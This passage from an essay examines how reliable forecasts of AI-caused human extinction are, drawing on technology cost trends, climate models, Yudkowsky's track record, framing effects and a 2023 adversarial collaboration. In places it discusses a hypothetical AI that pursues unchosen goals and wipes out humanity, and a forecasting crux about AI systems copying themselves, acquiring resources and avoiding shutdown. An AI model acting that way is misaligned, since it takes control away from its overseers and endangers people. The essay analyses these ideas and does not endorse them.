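| 5 | 59% | 41–86% | 8% |
| 20 | 12% | 5–31% | 1.3% |

The forecaster knows much less about the cost in twenty years than about next year's, since the top of the twenty-year range is more than six times the bottom. But a prediction that the technology will be cheaper is much safer for twenty years from now than for next year. So a distant outcome can be easier to predict than a near one, if the question is about direction and the trend is strong compared with the noise. With only five years of data, the chance that the technology would cost more after twenty years would be 8% instead of 1.3%.

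The method worked well on past data. When Farmer and Lafond scaled the errors by the formula, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed nearly the same distribution. But the simple formula somewhat underestimated the size of the errors. To match them closely, Farmer and Lafond had to allow for shocks that tend to continue in the same direction the next year. Some trends also broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless.

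One forecast gave a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. The price has since fallen by more than half. By contrast, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

The method needs a series of past costs, though, and the formula gives no result if *m* is zero. The 53 technologies were ones whose costs someone had recorded, so the sample probably leaves out many that failed.

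### Climate models

A forecaster who understands what drives a change can sometimes predict it without a past trend to extend. The world had cooled slightly between the 1940s and 1970, so early climate modellers who expected warming were predicting a change of direction. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed, and found that ten matched.

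A climate projection can fail because its model of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases is wrong, or because it assumes the wrong emissions. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for errors in assumed emissions, 14 of the 17 projections matched the observed warming. James Hansen's main 1988 scenario, for example, projected too much warming largely because it assumed more methane and CFCs than people went on to release. Governments had agreed to cut CFCs only in 1987.

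This is good evidence that the modellers understood the mechanism, and RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, drew that conclusion while admitting that the climate's exact sensitivity is still uncertain. But someone in 1988 who wanted to know the temperature thirty years later also needed to know the emissions, so the relevant figure for them is 10 out of 17. The projections also weren't fully independent, because later modellers built on earlier models.

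Climate is easier to predict than weather. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, but if the Earth absorbs more energy than it gives off, it has to warm. Long before anyone could see the warming, physicists had measured in laboratories how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

### Is the end of humanity an easy call?

The book's title is conditional, like a corrected climate projection. It predicts what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, not that somebody will. So poor forecasts of when AI will arrive don't refute it.

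Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has the same structure as the lottery example. They hold that engineers can't predict what a highly capable AI will want, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, without anyone choosing its goals. They argue that very few possible goals would be best served by keeping people alive, and that a superintelligence could get its way. They therefore treat the story in the middle of the book, in which an AI wipes out humanity, as only one possible path. *Resources for Part II*, also on the book's website, says that any particular path soon becomes very unlikely, but that the outcome can still be predictable if many paths lead to it.

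But in the lottery every draw is equally likely, and nobody knows how likely each possible AI goal is. Most arrangements of steel beams would fall down, yet most bridges stand because engineers don't arrange beams at random. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that bridge-builders understand their materials, while AI developers grow systems they don't understand. This is a reasonable ground for worry, but it leaves open how much training influences an AI's goals. Answering that requires facts about AI that we can't get by counting possible goals.

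Other reviewers made related objections. Lawfare called the thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argued that systems too complex to analyse can also be robust and correct themselves, as markets and institutions often do. If so, not understanding the path would be no reason to expect a bad outcome.

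Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* found a tension in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from natural selection. Yet they expect an AI that has worked out how DNA functions to design new forms of life quickly. A reader of Understanding AI replied that control doesn't require perfect prediction. Fast control systems in an experimental fusion reactor, for instance, hold a chaotic plasma in place by constantly correcting it. The reply is right about control, but physicists learned to do this over decades of building reactors and watching them fail. If an AI had to learn this way, people would have more time to notice.

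The philosopher David Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience, never from reasoning about ideas alone, and nobody has any experience of a superintelligence. Taken strictly, his view would rule out too much, including Szilard's 1933 prediction of a nuclear chain reaction, which nobody had seen either. But Szilard was reasoning about neutrons, which physicists had already studied in the laboratory. Hume's point is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, with predictions about a superintelligence better supported the more it would resemble systems people have already observed.

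Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference between weaker AI and a superintelligence is large. This is part of their case for catastrophe, because methods tested on weaker AI would then have to work on a superintelligence the first time. But if they are right about the difference, nobody can check the catastrophe argument beforehand the way researchers checked climate models, which makes near-certainty about it harder to justify.

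Some of their allies are less certain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Book Review*, agreed with the thesis once he had put "probably" before "dies". Quirk agreed that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but was less persuaded that it would choose to. He thought nobody should build one, whether the chance was 10%, 50% or 90%. He was most persuaded by a weaker claim in the book, that it is *not* an easy call that everything will be fine. This claim is much easier to defend than the title, and it may be enough to justify great caution.

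The fact that many people find the argument convincing is also weak evidence for it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) notes that people have expected many technological apocalypses and that these ideas spread in similar ways, which it takes as signs of a common pattern unrelated to how plausible each one is. It also grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs separate evaluation.

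### Can the risk have a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of estimating that risk.

An insurer uses past cases, such as the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no suitable reference class for extinction by AI. Astronomers can work out the risk from asteroids by combining physics with counts of asteroids and craters, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies enormously. A 2022 forecasting tournament included AI experts and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-range questions. A fairly worried expert (at the 75th percentile) gave a probability of extinction by AI at least a hundred times that of a fairly unworried superforecaster (at the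 25th). The campaign group PauseAI publishes a list of such estimates. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate is lower than the risk of extinction by asteroid, the medians from machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 were 5 to 10%, and Yudkowsky's is close to 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that someone can judge very small risks. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none of the disasters happens, that result is only 2.7 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates as under the first's, although the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. The Brier score is hardly more help, because saying 1% when the true chance is 0.01% worsens the score by an average of only about 0.0001 points per question.

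These objections apply to confident low estimates as well as high ones. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander criticized people who wanted to put the risk of a dangerous superintelligence at one in a million. Someone whose one-in-a-million judgements are calibrated could make one a day for about 2,700 years and expect to be wrong once. Very low estimates are also hard to reconcile with being open to new evidence. Someone who sees a 10% chance that later evidence will justify a 5% estimate should already estimate at least 0.5%.

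A person who refuses to put a number on the risk still has to decide what to do, and any decision implies that the risk is above or below some level. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must act, and they prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That approach works for undemanding measures such as reporting incidents. It can't settle whether to halt AI development worldwide, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, because whether a halt is justified depends on how high the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody should treat these estimates as measurements, but a rough personal estimate is still useful for making someone's reasoning explicit.

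Yudkowsky advises people not to use "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for such an estimate. One problem is that it combines how dangerous a superintelligence would be with whether anyone will build one. Suppose two people both think that a superintelligence, if built, would have a 90% chance of killing everyone. One thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building it, and the other thinks the chance is 10%. Their overall estimates are 18% and 81%, although they agree about the danger. Readers of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* discussed asking instead about a superintelligence built soon, with present techniques. One objected that nobody will build it with present techniques, and that much of the dispute is about whether later techniques will be good enough.

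### Yudkowsky's own record

When people can't check an argument, they often judge the person making it. Ben Garfinkel did this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, which is a reason to take his opinion seriously, but argued that people should be wary of deferring to him too much.

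Garfinkel's clearest examples were three early predictions:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a small project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, without needing enormous amounts of computing power.

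The first two failed. The third looks doubtful so far, since the leading systems come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, and several of those companies have stayed close together.

Some readers accused Garfinkel of picking out Yudkowsky's failures. He later wrote that in a second version of the essay he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. Selection weakens his case less than it would weaken a list of mistakes by experts in general. One person makes only a few dramatic predictions about the technology he considers most important, so three bad ones are a sizeable share.

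Yudkowsky's youth is a better excuse. He has asked people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, which would exclude the first two examples. That request is fair if his way of reasoning has changed, but in both 1999 and 2025 he expected a new technology to kill everyone unless somebody found a way to control it in time.

Yudkowsky's defenders also point to successes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls, in a blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that Yudkowsky took AI seriously for decades. During much of that time, most experts thought human-level AI too remote to discuss. One prediction that the book presents as an easy call, from 2006, was that a superintelligence could predict how some proteins fold. In 2020 the program AlphaFold did this for a great many proteins, though it was nowhere near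 a superintelligence. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave 8%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by about two to one.

Critics reply that Yudkowsky was right about AI's importance but wrong about how it would work, because he didn't expect neural networks to succeed as they have. Defenders say he thought only that no approach was clearly promising at the time. Others foresaw the arrival of AI without sharing his near-certainty about the outcome. In the late 2000s, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was already giving a median date of about 2028 for its arrival. Early foresight about AI therefore does little to support Yudkowsky's prediction of extinction.

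None of these predictions tests what a superintelligence would do to people. The failures were mostly about dates and routes, which the book now classes as hard calls, and the successes were about what AI would be able to do. The record is better evidence of how well Yudkowsky can tell easy calls from hard ones. He and Soares write that competent forecasting depends on this skill, and for years he was very confident about calls that turned out to be hard.

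## How does framing decide which failures count as evidence?

Garfinkel and his critics mostly agreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted but disagreed about which predictions to count. Everyone who uses a track record has to decide which past cases resemble the new one, whether safety or danger needs proof, and how to describe what happened. People usually have an opinion about the answer before they make these choices.

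### Choosing a comparison

Suppose someone wants a base rate for the claim that advanced AI will wipe out humanity. They could compare AI with other inventions, none of which has done so. They could compare the claim with earlier predictions that the world would end, and every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong. Or they could compare AI with a more capable species arriving somewhere new, as humans did when they reached continents where many large animals then died out.

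The comparison with species gives very different figures depending on which animals one counts. North America lost about 70% of its large-mammal genera (groups of closely related species) around the time people spread across it, while Africa lost less than 20%. Among mammals of all sizes, only about one species in twenty has died out since humans began to spread around the world. Changes in climate probably caused some of these losses too.

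Averaging the comparisons still requires choosing how much weight to give each one. Suppose the three give risks of 0.1%, 0.01% and 20%, where the 20% comes from the comparison with new species. With equal weights, the average is 6.7%, nearly all of it from that comparison. If that comparison gets a weight of only 1%, the average falls to about 0.25%. So people who disagree about the average are disagreeing about how much an AI would be like a new species.

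Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in their 2008 debate. Hanson compared the arrival of intelligent machines with the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. By his estimates, humanity's output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial economy. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it nearly 70 times faster again. Another such jump would make the economy double every three to twelve weeks. But in both earlier cases new methods had spread from one group to another, so he doubted that a single AI project would take over the world.

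Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had grouped these events by the shape of their growth curves rather than by their causes. He thought past cases are a good guide when the new case works in the same way, as one student's thesis resembles another's. He saw no such precedent for a mind that can redesign itself. Hanson answered that it is too easy to invent theories about causes, so people should test a theory on familiar cases before applying it to the distant future. Each had found a real weakness in the other's method, since Hanson's class has only two members and nobody had tested Yudkowsky's theory.

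In 2010 a LessWrong writer called taw classed predictions of superintelligence with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a 0% success rate. Yudkowsky has called disputes over which class to use "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's class with a different one.

People often call the use of comparable cases "the outside view". Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that they should drop the phrase because they also used it for many other things, including extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. The evidence for reference-class forecasting doesn't support these other methods, but the shared name makes them seem more credible. He advised people to name the method they actually used. This makes the choice of reference class visible, though it doesn't settle which class is right.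 A listener can do little with "the outside view says AI is safe", but can question whether "predictions of the end of the world have always failed" is a relevant comparison.

### Proof of danger or proof of safety

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching because they feared the boosters' rubber seals would not work in the cold. Normally they had to show that a launch was safe, but this time, as the engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified, they had to prove that it was unsafe, and they could not. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

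Hot gas had damaged the booster seals on several shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch, but every shuttle had returned safely. The engineer Roger Boisjoly regarded those flights as near-disasters, while managers took them as a sign that the seals could stand some damage. The night before the launch, the people discussing it compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear link with temperature. The link became clear when a presidential commission later added the undamaged flights. The seals had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

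American regulators have placed the burden of proof on opposite sides for different products. From the 1920s, makers of leaded petrol argued that they should stop selling it only if somebody proved it was harmful. Their chief medical adviser, Robert Kehoe, defended this position for decades, while the industry paid for much of the research. The maker of a new medicine, however, had to show that it was safe before selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. If it had been harmless, probably nobody would now count her refusal as a failed warning, because she had only asked for proof, whereas someone giving the same warning about leaded petrol would have had to supply it.

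*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to show how much framing can matter. One side has a star, three others might have one, and two do not. Someone can answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether one could. If a star means disaster, a person who demands proof of danger will act on the first figure and a person who demands proof of safety will act on the second, though both have the same information. Anyone who has to bet on the die still needs a single number, which is 2.5/6, or 42%, if each of the three doubtful sides has an even chance of a star.

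What people call a failed warning also depends on their default assumption. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander asked who will have been right if everyone is still alive in 2100. Survival would be only about 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts' (0.996 versus 0.97), so it would barely favour the superforecasters. Someone who thinks danger needs proof will still be tempted to count the experts' forecast as a false alarm.

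### Describing the event

People's estimates also depend on how the possibilities are described. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students how likely various causes were for a randomly chosen death in the United States. On average, the students put natural causes at 58%, but their estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. They put unnatural causes at 32%, but their estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

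Tversky and Koehler's explanation, which they called support theory, is that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against B is

support for A / (support for A + support for B).

Splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. Suppose "disaster" has a support of 1 and "no disaster" a support of 4, so disaster seems 20% likely. Writers can change that figure without any new information about the technology. If one writer describes three kinds of disaster, each with a support of 0.8, the total rises to 2.4 and disaster seems 37.5% likely. If another then describes several ways things could go well and doubles the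 support for "no disaster" to 8, the figure drops to 23%.

A longer list isn't always more misleading, however. About 92% of the deaths were natural, so splitting natural causes made the students' estimates more accurate, while splitting unnatural ones made them less accurate.

People can badly underestimate the possibilities that a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". For another group, the researchers removed several of the main reasons, which should have raised that share to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake. A planner who lists four risks will therefore probably give too little weight to other risks, and a pessimist who lists four ways to survive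 will probably give too little weight to other ways.

The effect can also go the other way. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing unusual examples of an event made it seem less likely, presumably because people thought about weak cases and neglected the common ones. So an exotic story about how AI could destroy humanity may reassure some readers.

Two people can also describe the same failure in ways that support opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky cited governments' handling of COVID-19 as evidence that they are generally incompetent and will also fail to control AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the pandemic also showed how wary people are of new technology, and that this wariness might slow AI down. One critic objected that such a wary society would have banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Ngo replied that people don't oppose technology rationally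 enough to target the most dangerous kinds, and that there had been a ban, though it did not last. The critic was right to test Ngo's description on a case he hadn't invented it to explain.

### Reading the same evidence differently

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. The studies used different methods: one compared the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which result.

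Students on both sides of the death penalty debate thought the study they agreed with was more convincing and better done, whichever method it used. At the end, both groups said their original views had become stronger.

The students could reasonably think less of the study that contradicted their view. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks that 70% of studies are sound and reach the right answer 90% of the time, and that the rest are right half the time. By Bayes' rule, she should give a study that agrees with her a 22% chance of being flawed, and one that disagrees a 45% chance. But the two studies are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so after reading both she should still be 80% sure. The students went wrong by becoming more confident. They used their opinion to discount a study, then treated its perceived weakness as further support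 for that opinion.

Later research suggests that such polarization is less common than the experiment's fame implies. The students reported only how they thought their views had changed. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) also found that people reported becoming more extreme, but attitudes measured before and after showed no such change. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) showed large samples of Americans evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides tended to shift their views in the direction of the evidence, whether or not it fit what they already believed. Prior opinions clearly affect how people rate evidence, but it is doubtful that mixed evidence often drives people further apart.

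Tetlock studied how experts respond when their own forecasts fail. He asked specialists to forecast events such as the future of the Soviet Union and questioned them again once the outcome was known. Those who had been wrong often said that they had nearly been right, that they were only too early, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that they had made the safer mistake. Some who had expected the Communist Party to keep power pointed to the coup of August 1991, which they thought had almost succeeded. Experts whose forecasts had come true seldom said that they had nearly been wrong. Many of the experts who were wrong had told Tetlock beforehand how likely the outcome would be if their theory was right and if it was wrong, and they later changed their views less than those answers required.

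Such excuses can be true. A friend who warns a drug user may be right about the danger but wrong about the dose, and a pandemic did ruin sensible forecasts of air travel. Tetlock's experts were biased because they looked for excuses only after failures. Someone who blames a forecast's failure on an unlikely shock should be equally ready to attribute a forecast's success to one.

People can also explain away an opponent's belief by its origin. Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, suggested that people may think it good to prevent human extinction because evolution favoured those who wanted humanity to grow, rather than because they have judged the matter well. A reader, Cody Fenwick, replied that such stories are just as easy to tell about the opposite belief. Pessimism, for instance, could have helped our ancestors notice dangers. He thought the argument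 should carry no weight without supporting findings from evolutionary psychology. Explanations by motive should meet the same standard. Claims that planners are hopeful because they need hope, or that doomsayers are gloomy because gloom sells books, are not evidence until someone measures the effect.

### When people should move apart

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp (2014) proved in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* that two people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If the evidence depends only on whether a hypothesis is true, two people who agree on how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false, must use the same likelihood ratio, so their confidence moves in the same direction. But evidence often depends on something else as well, and if they disagree about that, the ratio can be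 above 1 for one person and below 1 for the other.

For example, suppose Anna and Ben both give a new technology a 50% chance of being dangerous, and then a panel of scientists announces that it is safe. They agree on how often each kind of panel would announce this. An industry-controlled panel would do so most often when the technology is dangerous.

| Kind of panel | Chance it says "safe" if the technology is dangerous | Chance it says "safe" if the technology is safe |
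|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 80% |
| Under industry control | 90% | 50% |

Anna is 90% sure that the panel is independent. For her, the chance of the announcement is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 27%, if the technology is dangerous, and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 77%, if it is safe. Her likelihood ratio is 0.27/0.77, or 0.35, so her probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 50% to 26%. Ben gives the panel only a 10% chance of being independent. For him, the chance of the announcement is 83% if the technology is dangerous and 53% if it is safe. His likelihood ratio is 1.57, so his probability that the technology is dangerous rises from 50% to 61%. Neither has made a mistake, and each would accept the other's arithmetic.

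The result gives the symmetry objection some support, because two people who blame the puzzle players' failures on different causes can rationally revise their beliefs in opposite directions. But it doesn't justify picking whichever cause is convenient after seeing the failures.

Anna and Ben could still make progress by discussing the panel. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior probabilities can't keep disagreeing once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that they both know them, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that it is doubtful whether people have identical priors in practice. If they don't, even long and honest discussion may not lead them to agree.

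### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Participants in the 2022 tournament had an incentive to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not change either side's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the case for AI risk properly. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, brought together a smaller group for a more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the results.

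Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The sceptics did a median of 80 hours of work and the concerned group 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which both tried to summarize the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts on AI risk.

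The organisers defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. After eight weeks the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six credited the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned an argument about comparisons, after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared.

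Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was much like the other side's own list. This is only a moderately demanding test, because someone can repeat an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Three of the concerned participants also said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics. Still, 80 hours is far more than most people spend on an opposing view.

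The two groups' expectations for the next few years don't explain their disagreement either. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and collected forecasts on the 33 most promising that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 percentage points and a "no" would narrow it to 19. Together they put the chance of a "yes" at about 22%, so they could expect the answer to reduce their 22.7-point disagreement by only about one point.

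The median sceptic was bound to expect little change in their estimate, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. But the two groups also disagreed about whose opinion counts as evidence. The concerned participants would have become much less worried if leading alignment researchers had halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not have changed their estimates at all. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds.

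Participants sometimes disagreed even about whether an event should make them more or less worried about a catastrophe. If AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 said they would be more worried, eight said less and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that powerful AI had arrived. Like Anna and Ben, they would attribute the same event to different causes.

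Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the remaining disagreement to differences that go beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and mentioned earlier scares such as the year-2000 bug, while the concerned participants thought of humans and other large mammals. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary for humanity to die out or to survive alongside machines cleverer than itself. One participant described the two ways of thinking as "default-success", in which many things must go wrong before people die out, and "default-failure", in which many things must go right for them to survive.

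The size of the disagreement depended on the question. The two groups' final median estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a large fall in human well-being.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptical |
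|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a median, so the columns need not add up to 100%.) With this wording, the two groups put the probability of a bad outcome at 40% and 30%. Some of that agreement comes from combining extinction with milder harms, and the groups still differed greatly about when the harm would occur. Their agreement about the next millennium would be of little help to a government deciding what to do this decade.

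Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related complaint in reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024). His estimates were generally similar to those of the concerned group, but he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. He found the emphasis on extinction confusing and possibly misleading, because he could fully accept an argument that killing everybody is hard and still have most of his worry.

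The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how often argument fails to change minds. Their forecasts were also unstable. After spending about ten minutes on a question about AI killing people in two separate and worsening incidents by 2030, the median concerned participant said such incidents would put the risk of a later catastrophe at 37%. After about an hour's work on the question, the median answer was 17%, below their original estimate of 25%. The concerned participants had also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them during the project because governments were paying attention. People may be poor at predicting what would change their minds.

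### Remedies that researchers have tested

Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) repeated the death-penalty experiment with two kinds of advice. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first group was as biased as students who had received no advice. In the second group, both the unequal ratings and the polarization disappeared.

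The advice also applies to track records. Someone who dismisses a failed warning because its author was young could ask whether they would have dismissed it for that reason if it had come true. A reader who thinks Raemon's exercise discredits plans could ask what they would have concluded if all nine plans had worked. If they would have concluded nothing because the exercise is only a puzzle game, then the failures shouldn't count for much either.

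Trying to imagine too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) asked people who already knew how an event had turned out to think of other ways it could have gone. Thinking of two was easy, but people who had to think of ten found it hard, took the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened, and showed more hindsight bias than before.

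Training helps somewhat with ordinary forecasts. In Tetlock's tournaments on world politics, forecasters who received less than an hour's instruction, including how to look for comparable cases, had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. Most of the questions resolved within a year, and many had obvious comparisons, so the gain may be smaller where people can't agree on a reference class.

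Evidence can also change people's minds when it addresses their particular reasons for a belief. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that responded to their specific evidence. Their belief fell substantially, the effect lasted, and it also appeared when people thought they were talking to a human. But conspiracy theories usually involve claims about the past that someone can check, and the participants in the AI project had few such facts to offer each other.

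Adversarial collaborations have a modest record of changing minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own idea holds and when their opponent's does. These are the participants' own accounts, and people who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open-minded than most.

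The main advantage of adversarial collaborations is that opponents state what each view predicts before they know which result they will have to explain. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two preregistered studies, with 6,181 participants, that tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and resistance to evidence. In a dispute about long-range predictions, each side could similarly assign probabilities to a shared list of nearer-term events.

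Such a list also shows how much each result should count. In the AI project, the median concerned participant gave the question about copying and avoiding shutdown a 25% chance of a "yes", and the median sceptic gave it 1%. A "yes" would therefore favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, while a "no" would favour the sceptics' by only 0.99 to 0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. Without these numbers, sceptics might treat a "no" as a decisive failure for the concerned group, and the concerned group might dismiss it. Ten independent questions with the same forecasts, all answered "no", would together favour the sceptics by about 16 to 1.

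Stating predictions in advance is harder when a theory implies little about the near future. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, points out that a theory may need extra assumptions before it predicts anything about an experiment designed mainly for a rival. Its supporters then have little confidence in the prediction and can blame the assumptions if it fails. A test chosen because every theory makes a prediction about it can also turn out to be unimportant to all of them. Near-term predictions are especially hard to derive from Yudkowsky's claim that the path is unpredictable but the outcome certain, or from a sceptic's claim that people will somehow adapt.

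Even so, both sides could write down in advance which excuses they would accept. A forecaster who expects a technology by 2035 could state how late it can arrive before the forecast counts as wrong rather than just too early, and which shocks would void the forecast. Tetlock's experts chose their excuses after the event, when no one could tell whether an excuse was valid or just convenient.

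## What do the AI forecasts made so far show?

AI forecasts have erred in different directions depending on their subject. Forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. Most of the now-past dates that people predicted for human-level AI, or for machines taking over some job, were too early. Almost all the graded forecasts that gave probabilities covered no more than about three years.

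### Dates for human-level AI

*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a teaching page, lists some early predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation.

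In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. In a talk about this work, Armstrong also described a claim that was too pessimistic. Nine years after the hopeful Dartmouth conference of 1956, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit.

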